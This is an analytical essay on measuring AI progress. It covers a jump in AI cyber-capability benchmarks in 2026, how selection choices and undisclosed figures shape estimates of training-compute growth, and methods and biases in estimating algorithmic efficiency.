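Later results suggest that AlexNet marked the start of a faster trend. In 2012, AlexNet cut the lowest error rate by about a third, far more than the improvement the year before. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives error rates of 15.3% for AlexNet and 4.5% for a program from 2015, so the rate kept falling by about a third a year.

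### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. The index had followed a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

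Some sceptics had thought the two models were equally good, partly because of which results they had seen. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic released in April. Many of the available tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference, which became clear only after harder tests came out.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because spending also jumped. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

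Seven months is far below the ten-year threshold, but that threshold suits ships and bridges better than AI. If a new system is F times as good as an exponential trend predicts, it is ahead by

D = ln F/μ

so the same leap counts for fewer years when the earlier trend was faster.

| Earlier doubling time | Years ahead after a tenfold leap | Leap needed to be ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 332 | 1.07-fold |
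| 10 years | 33 | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 32-fold |
| 4.7 months | 1.3 | about 50-million-fold |

The last doubling time is a February 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It applies to the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, those were tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the trend stood at 16 minutes, a model ten years ahead of it would have to complete tasks that take an expert about 1,500 years. A search for ten-year discontinuities would therefore almost never find one in this field, however abrupt the progress was. On slow trends, the same search finds them too easily. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, so almost any large pyramid would have been centuries ahead of the trend.

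Years and months are still useful units for people who have to prepare. If a bank needs six months to replace its vulnerable software, a seven-month surprise uses up all of that time. Seven months is also about half the length of the trend Epoch AI had to work with. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on the same index, the best open-weight model scores about where the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. The jump was therefore about as large as the gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

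It was unclear at first whether Mythos Preview was an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Historically, the two often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because the first point on a faster trend is always ahead of the old trend. AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had clearly beaten its 4.7-month trend, but it couldn't tell whether this would continue. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the models completed nearly all of them. Some of the tests in Epoch AI's index come from AISI, so AISI's finding is not fully independent support for Epoch AI's result.

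Later models kept improving quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from a simulated attack on a better-defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. This makes it less likely that the advance in April was a one-off, but the test measures only complete success, so it doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding.

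Whether Mythos Preview broke a trend also depends on what the trend is plotted against. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model was not a trend break after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed. He thought the real break was that developers could make models larger again. On that view, the jump in hacking ability came from an increase in the resources that went into the model.

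## Measuring growth in AI training compute

To say whether Claude Mythos Preview used an unusual amount of resources, a forecaster needs to know how fast those resources normally grow. The usual measure is training compute. Published estimates of its growth range from less than 1.5-fold to about 11.5-fold a year, although the analysts studied many of the same models.

### OpenAI's fifteen systems

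The highest growth estimate comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". It gives a doubling time of 3.4 months from 2012 onwards, or growth of about 11.5-fold a year. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

The trend came from 15 systems. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The second condition selects systems by the same quantity the chart measures, and it excluded some very important work. OpenAI listed several of the excluded results separately, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer used only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet had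 almost five years earlier. A line through those two points gives a doubling time of about 14 months.

OpenAI's choice is appropriate for studying the largest training runs, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much compute an important AI advance usually takes.

The lowest growth estimate comes from Alex Lyzhov, who added seven later models to OpenAI's data in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) recounts his observation that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That implies a doubling time of more than two years. AlphaGo Zero was so large for its time that growth looks very steep on a curve that ends with it and almost flat on one that starts from it.

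### Why larger samples gave about fourfold growth

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 AI systems, which became the basis of Epoch AI's database. They found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to early 2022, or grew 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to May 2024, using 333 compute estimates for the years since 2010, up from 98. It found growth of 4.1-fold a year and recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary of several related trends.

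Sevilla and colleagues re-ran their analysis on nearly the same years as OpenAI's to see why OpenAI's figure was so much higher. They also tried leaving out the systems that used exceptionally large amounts of compute for their time.

| Sample | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2012–2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 9.5-fold |
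| The same, without the largest-scale systems | 24 | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2012–2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| The same, without the largest-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

Doubling the number of systems lowered the growth rate from 11.5-fold to 9.5-fold, and adding four more years lowered it to 4.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of systems accounts for about a fifth of the total drop and the choice of period for the rest. The largest systems greatly affect the growth rate over the short period but hardly affect it over the long one.

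Chance may also have played a part. With only 31 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the short period's doubling time is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both OpenAI's figure and the long-run one.

From December 2017 to February 2022, compute doubled every 4.5 months, so growth was faster in each period than over both combined. This is possible because the line fitted to the first period ends at about 10^21 operations, while the line fitted to the second starts in the same month at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. Seven very large systems, including several versions of AlphaGo, appeared in the last 27 months of the first period and pulled up the end of its line. A smaller gap remains without them, so the mix of ordinary models in the dataset may have changed as well.

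Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the largest systems as a separate trend that began in late 2015 and doubled about every ten months. They first picked these systems by eye, then set a statistical threshold that selected the same ones. Other thresholds gave doubling times of 10 to 12 months, so the exact cutoff affects the estimate much less than the decision to split the data does. They said they were not confident in that decision.

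The growth estimate in Epoch AI's 2024 update still depended on whether it included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest models had grown more slowly since about 2018, at 4.2-fold a year without the two models and 3.3-fold with them. Over five years, those rates compound to about 1,300-fold and 390-fold growth. Epoch AI left the two models out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which made them unusual examples of modern machine learning. That was a good reason in 2024, but it is somewhat weaker now that developers also train language models by trial and error.

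### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI's main trend covers notable models, which have to meet at least one of several criteria. These criteria have changed since 2022.

| Criterion | 2022 | May 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Performance | Important advance in the state of the art | State of the art on a recognised benchmark | State of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark |
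| Use | Notable deployment | Product with significant use | Over 1 million monthly users |
| Training cost | None | None | Over $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model's cost if that is higher |
| History | Historical importance | Historical importance | Historical significance |
| Staff judgement | For models from 2020 onwards | Not listed | Any model of similar importance |

The citation rule favours published research and older models. A model released last month can't have 5,000 citations, however important it is. Less-cited papers also tend to describe smaller experiments, so raising the threshold mainly removes low-compute models. Epoch AI describes the threshold inconsistently. The database's main page still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations, and the change log has no entry for the increase.

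Selecting models by performance or use favours well-funded developers, since extra compute usually improves results and few small laboratories have a million users. Judging historical significance depends on hindsight. According to Epoch AI, its database has 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years, and the earlier ones came largely from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. Within a family of related models, the database also favours the version that used the most compute.

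The cost criterion is closest to selecting on compute itself, because a training run's cost is roughly its compute divided by the amount of compute a dollar buys. Very few models cost a million dollars to train before the late 2010s, so the criterion adds large, recent models and almost no early ones, which makes the curve steeper.

The 1% rule has a further effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar is rising 1.49-fold. The compute needed to reach 1% of the highest cost therefore grows by about

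3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2-fold a year

Models that qualify only through this rule must keep pace with that threshold, so their compute would appear to grow about fivefold a year even if the compute of ordinary models grew much more slowly. The rule wasn't among the criteria in May 2024, so it can't explain the 4.1-fold result, but it could affect later estimates.

Sevilla and colleagues expected their preference for notable models to make growth look slower, because the largest systems had grown more slowly than the rest since 2016. But growth can also look faster if large models enter the dataset mainly in later years. The net effect depends on when the models entered, so the direction of the bias is hard to know without data on the models that were left out.

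### Ranking models by their compute

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The definition is now the top five in the guide to the database's fields, but still the top ten on the main page. Both rules select models by training compute, the same quantity plotted on the vertical axis. As in a record series, the threshold can never fall, and models whose compute is overestimated are more likely to qualify.

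The exact definition also affects the estimated growth rate. Under the earlier definition from Sevilla and colleagues, which compared each model with others released at around the same time, the 2024 data showed training compute growing 3.7-fold a year. Under the top-ten definition, it grew 5.3-fold a year. Over five years, the higher rate implies about six times as much growth.

As with records, some of the faster growth could come from a larger pool of models. Suppose, for illustration, that models released at about the same time differ in compute with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Among 20 such models, the tenth largest is close to the median. Among 200, it is about 1.64 standard deviations above the median, or about 44 times as large. If the pool grew from 20 to 200 over 14 years, this alone would add

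44^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 31% a year

That would be enough to turn the 4.1-fold growth of notable models into about 5.4-fold growth for the top ten. The numbers are only an example, and leading companies may really have increased their training compute faster than everyone else.

A fixed compute threshold can cause the opposite error and understate growth. Epoch AI also labels models that used more than 10^23 operations as large-scale. Suppose models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^21 to 10^23 operations in one year and from 10^23 to 10^25 three years later. Typical compute would have grown 100-fold, from 10^22 to 10^24. A chart of large-scale models would show only tenfold growth, from about 10^23 to a typical value of 10^24.

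### How much the samples agree

The best evidence that selection has a limited effect is that Epoch AI found similar growth rates in several different groups of models. The results below run to May 2024.

| Models | Starting date | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1-fold | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top 10 | 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | About 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
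| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5-fold | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 | 5.3-fold | 2.5–10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 | 4.9-fold | 3.8–6.1 |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 | 7.1-fold | 4.8–10.1 |

The obvious exception is the 9.5-fold rate for notable language models. Epoch AI attributes it to early language models using little compute and then catching up with the largest models in other fields, after which their growth slowed. This fits the slower growth after 2020. Someone who began in 2017 and looked only at language models would therefore have projected far too much growth for the following years. Restricting the sample to OpenAI's five main GPT models gives an even higher rate, 10.9-fold, but with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

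The estimated growth rate depends little on how many models are counted as frontier. For every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, the growth rate from 2010 to 2024 was between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI also found no statistically significant difference in growth rates between the top 5, top 10 and top 15. Starting that analysis in 2017 or 2019 gave similar results.

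Like Farmer and Lafond's random draws, these tests can't detect a problem that affects every sample. The samples overlap, because the top 5 models are all in the top 10, and most of the leading companies' largest models are in both. The samples also all come from one database, so they share its search methods and estimates. A very large model trained in secret would be missing from every row of the table. Growth in the number of models would also affect every cutoff.

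The agreement was also much weaker in earlier data. Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives roughly 8 × 10^24 or 7 × 10^25 operations for the largest model at the time of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is between the two, at 2 × 10^25. A forecaster in 2020 could have chosen either sample for good reasons and been wrong by a factor of about three.

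### Estimating compute that companies don't disclose

For a well-documented language model, researchers can estimate training compute in two ways. The first counts operations:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. The second method multiplies chip-hours by the chips' maximum speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved.

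Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens. The first method uses those two figures and gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The second uses 1.72 million chip-hours, a maximum speed of 312 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%, and gives 7.7 × 10^23. The 9% difference between the estimates is trivial on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude.

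Many developers don't publish their models' training compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. When a developer doesn't disclose compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from leaks, the model's test scores or partial information about hardware. It labels estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence.

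Test scores are a particularly poor basis for estimating training compute. If an analyst infers a model's compute from its scores, the estimate can't serve as independent evidence that more compute leads to better scores. The estimate will also be too high if the developer got those scores through better training methods instead of more compute.

Errors matter most at the end of the curve. In a mid-2026 summary, Epoch AI listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. This implies that training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The true rate would be 3.4-fold if the Grok 4 estimate were three times too high, and 5.3-fold if it were three times too low. A straight line fitted to many models would change less, unless companies' secrecy pushed all the recent estimates in the same direction.

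If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations one year after Grok 4. No run that size is known. Growth may have slowed, or someone may have trained a larger model without disclosing enough for an estimate, and the data on known training runs isn't enough to tell which. Across all notable models, undisclosed figures for the largest recent systems bias the growth trend downward, while delays in adding less prominent systems, sometimes of months, bias it upward.

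### Forecasting how many models will pass a threshold

Missing models matter to governments because regulators need to know how many models their rules will cover. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median forecast for models above 10^26 operations was 81.

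They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned part of it to training and divided that part among models of different sizes. To estimate growth in the total, they combined the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute in Epoch AI's database from 2017 to 2023 with a forecast of 3.4-fold a year based on chip production and use. They gave the forecast three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1-fold a year.

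Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models to see how compute was divided among models. They acknowledge that this probably makes their median forecasts too low, since the database leaves out models that don't meet its criteria. The problem should be small close to the frontier, where nearly every model is notable for its cost or performance, but it grows for models of a given size as the frontier moves past them. A model trained with 10^25 operations was among the largest in 2023, but by 2028 it could be too ordinary for anyone to record. Kumar and Manning could have corrected for this by assuming that smaller models receive a larger share of compute, but they couldn't tell how large the correction should be and left it out of their main forecast.

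Their 90% intervals cover uncertainty about quantities such as compute growth, but not about missing models. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within the intervals. This result is weaker support than it seems, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and the observed counts came from the same database. A model missing from the forecast was therefore usually missing from the test as well.

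They also sensibly dropped the 2024 data because recent models were still being added. In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 operations, compared with the 24 that Kumar and Manning cite for the end of 2024.

Missing models distort an estimate of total compute much less. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training compute in the data. A hundred missing small models would barely change that total, but they would matter a lot to a regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire.

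### Training runs, chips and running models

In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, based on the top five models. The mid-2026 summary gives the same rate, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Other measures of AI compute grow at different rates and are easy to confuse with this one.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
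|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 2.6-fold | Latest year |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Latest year |

Installed capacity builds up from chip sales over time. If sales grow as exp(rt) and no chips wear out, the total sold grows as exp(rt)/r. Sales and capacity therefore grow at the same rate in the long run, but their growth rates can differ for years after a surge in sales. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, which helps explain why Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An analyst whose data began in 2022 would find faster growth than one whose data began in 2024. Epoch AI found some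 signs that sales growth had slowed further since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and might only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

The capacity to run models depends on more than the number of operations a chip can perform. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as the chips' 8-bit computing power. The 4.6-fold figure measures growth in inference capacity, so it is not a sound basis for estimating training growth, even though the resulting number would be plausible.

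Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips because companies can devote a larger share of their chips to one model or train it for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, among top models since 2018, training time grew 1.53-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplying these gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, but the compute estimates grew 4.2-fold. The two rates differ because different models are missing different figures. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, so the breakdown of the trend depends on which figures each developer disclosed.

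Data centres offer a partly independent check. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest one had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs also became about 1.5 times as long each year, the largest site could support about fivefold growth in training compute a year (3.3 × 1.5). This matches the estimate from the models. But the data centre series covers only about two years, and a company that owns enough chips for a huge training run may use them to serve customers instead.

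The training figures also leave out much of the compute used to develop a model. Sevilla and colleagues recorded only the final training run, because papers often don't report the earlier runs that developers used to choose a model's settings. If half of a company's training compute went to failed runs, the curve would omit that half.

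## Measuring algorithmic efficiency in AI

Even a record that included every failed run would show only how much compute developers used, without showing how efficiently they used it. Algorithmic efficiency is usually measured by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to match an older method's performance. With a gain of three, the new method needs a third as much compute. Sherry and Thompson's survey left out neural networks, for which published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year.

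### Matching AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. Hernandez and Brown's own copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each did at least as well, and counted the operations. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

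The trend follows only the most efficient network up to each date, so it is a record series. VGG-11, for example, eventually became more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach any given accuracy, so it had no effect on the result. The 44-fold figure therefore describes the best public method, not a typical network of the time.

A fixed accuracy target keeps the unit constant, but small choices near the target can change the measured efficiency gain a lot. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images and gained 0.3 percentage points over the other 28. If its makers had stopped after 62 passes, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also gave the later networks a smoother schedule for reducing the size of each adjustment during training. This change often made the networks' measured efficiency two to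 four times as high, with little effect on their final accuracy.

Other features of the method make progress look slower than it was. Designers of later networks wanted the best final accuracy and had no reason to reach AlexNet's level quickly. The series also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. Matching AlexNet with a scaled-up version of an earlier system would have taken far more compute, but nobody knows how much. Hernandez and Brown thought that such first-time achievements might represent efficiency gains of 100-fold or more, and that their estimate was probably too low overall.

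They found much faster progress on some other tasks.

| Task | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling, AlexNet's level | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| Image labelling, level of a 2015 network | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The last two rows each show one research group improving its own recent system, so there is no reason to expect those rates to last. All the tasks had attracted heavy investment and were widely agreed to have shown large progress, so a task on which researchers had worked hard and failed could not have appeared in the table. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged this and said they didn't know how far the trend applied elsewhere.

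"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplies a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported, for a total of 7.5 million. The paper calls this estimate speculative. The calculation combines efficiency gains in image classifiers with the compute used to train a Go program.

### A curve through 231 language models

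Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided relying on one target by fitting an equation to models of very different sizes. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next. They started from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

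L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. A, B, α and β are constants, and larger exponents α and β mean that loss falls faster as models and datasets grow.

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra data:

N_eff = N·exp(α′t) and D_eff = D·exp(β′t)

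where t is the number of years since a reference date. Putting D_eff into the formula turns the data term into (B/D^β)·exp(−β_year·t), where β_year = β·β′. Models with different amounts of data provide an estimate of β, and models from different dates provide an estimate of β_year. The rate of progress in using data is then

β′ = β_year/β

Dividing by β converts a yearly fall in loss into the amount of extra data that would have produced it. If the estimate of β is too small, progress looks faster than it was. The parameter term works the same way. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years.

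This approach assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, that everyone has equally good methods at any given time, and that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. The last two assumptions have turned out to matter a great deal.

The researchers collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, each scored on one of three standard text collections. About 231 had the necessary information, and the main analysis used at most three per paper. When a paper reported ten or more models, they favoured those with the lowest loss. This rule could create some apparent progress if later papers tried more variations before reporting their best.

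"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of its equation for language model loss. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The result is usually summarized as eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year.

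Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and noted that no comparison in their data showed a gain close to that size. They also measured efficiency against single performance targets, as Hernandez and Brown had done. Using two models from 2019 as targets, they found that efficiency doubled every 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's level of performance but every 5.9 months at GPT-2's.

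### When developers choose their own scale

In August 2025, Whitfill challenged the assumption of equal methods in a paper titled *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. He pointed out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after learning how good their methods are, for example from small trial runs. Hidden differences in the quality of methods may therefore be correlated with scale, which would bias the estimated rate of progress.

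To see how, let ε be the amount by which a developer's methods are better than the average for that date. Suppose for simplicity that the parameter term and E are both negligible. Taking logarithms then gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year·t − βε

An analyst can't observe ε, so the regression leaves it out:

ln L = b − β̂ ln D − β̂_year·t

where b is a constant and the hats mark estimates. If developers with better methods also use more data, models with large datasets have low loss for two reasons. The regression attributes both to the data, so β̂ is too large. That leaves too little improvement to attribute to the passage of time, and β̂_year/β̂ is too small. If developers with better methods use less data, both errors reverse and progress looks too fast.

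The size of the bias depends on four quantities. Let g be the true rate of progress, β_year/β, and let s be the yearly growth rate of datasets. Let c be the covariance between ln D and ε, and let v be the variance of ln D after removing its trend over time. In a large sample, Whitfill's result can take the form

β̂ = β(1 + c/v)

ĝ + s = (g + s)/(1 + c/v)

Effective data grows at the rate g + s, where g comes from better methods and s from larger datasets. An error in β̂ distorts the estimate of this total, and because the analyst knows s, the whole error ends up in ĝ. As long as c is greater than −v, a positive correlation makes progress look too slow and a negative one makes it look too fast.

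Whitfill tested this with simulated losses, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true progress in data efficiency at 45% a year, about half of what they had found. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warned against taking these exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume.

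The direction of the real bias is uncertain. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the correlation positive. But a company whose methods already put it ahead may see no need to pay for more scale, which would make it negative. The choice of models could also make it negative, because a paper about a small model is more likely to attract attention if its method is clever, while a very large model can attract attention through size alone.

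Whitfill's evidence that the bias might be large comes from estimates of the exponent β. Researchers who train their own models choose the dataset sizes, so their estimates don't have this bias. He cites experiments that put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, he suggests, progress might be overstated by a factor of about nine (0.37/0.04). He describes this as very much a first pass, because the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons.

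Ho and colleagues had already noticed that their exponents differed from those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and explained the difference another way. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations. Over much of that range, formulas with quite different exponents predict similar slopes, so it is hard to tell from the data which formula is right. In Ho and colleagues' fit, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found −0.048 in 2020 by training their own models, so a small exponent can arise without any selection by developers.

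The formula above also suggests that selection can't explain most of the gap. The simulation results imply that s is about 0.95, which means that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' coefficients give a ĝ of about 0.9. If selection had reduced β from 0.37 to 0.04, then 1 + c/v would be 0.11, and the true rate would be

g = 0.11 × (0.9 + 0.95) − 0.95 ≈ −0.75

If selection had reduced the exponent ninefold, methods would have to have become much worse every year, which nobody believes. Even with no progress at all, selection could have at most halved the exponent. The ninefold figure avoids this problem by correcting β̂ but not β̂_year, although the same bias affects both. This calculation ignores model size, so it is only a rough check, but it suggests that selection alone is unlikely to have caused a ninefold error. A twofold error, as in the simulation, is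 much more plausible.

There is now direct evidence of large hidden differences between developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how efficiently each major developer used compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even among models from the same developer and period, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th.

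Developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which would make Ho and colleagues' method overstate progress, but this relationship was not statistically significant. Progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data, or about 3.5-fold a year. Separate estimates for each developer remove the bias from lasting differences between companies, but not the bias that arises if a company saves its largest training runs for its best methods.

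### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version (ablation), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The best method of adjusting parameters reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, and a change in where the network rescales its internal signals reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Most other changes had smaller effects.

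Multiplying the individual gains implied that all the changes together, including the invention of the Transformer, should cut compute 21.7-fold, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the original. Removing one modern part from a system designed around it can exaggerate how much that part contributed to progress.

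Published estimates for methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, such as better data, added less than another tenfold. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of roughly 290-fold. They found a possible explanation when they trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute.

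The advantage grows because loss falls faster for the Transformer as compute increases. Above a floor of 1.9, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067) to match a Transformer trained with C. Dividing by C gives

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

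Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the gain about 2.4-fold. The smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017 showed almost no such effect.

A second improvement, in how developers divide compute between model size and data, also depended on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data about equally. Getting this balance wrong wastes little compute in a small training run but much more in a very large one.

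Extrapolating the results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a level typical of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to Transformers trained according to the 2020 advice contributes a factor of 352, the corrected balance a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

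The comparison with 22,000-fold is less favourable than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues apply that figure to 2012–2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014–2023. At 2.8-fold a year, the longer period would give about 93,000-fold, leaving about 28-fold unexplained instead of the 6.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues report.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the experiments. The models in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM used roughly 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations, changes the total gain to 485-fold or 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the study extrapolated to 10^23 operations and estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold. That was close to Ho and colleagues'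 estimate, but with so much uncertainty, the match was weak evidence for either.

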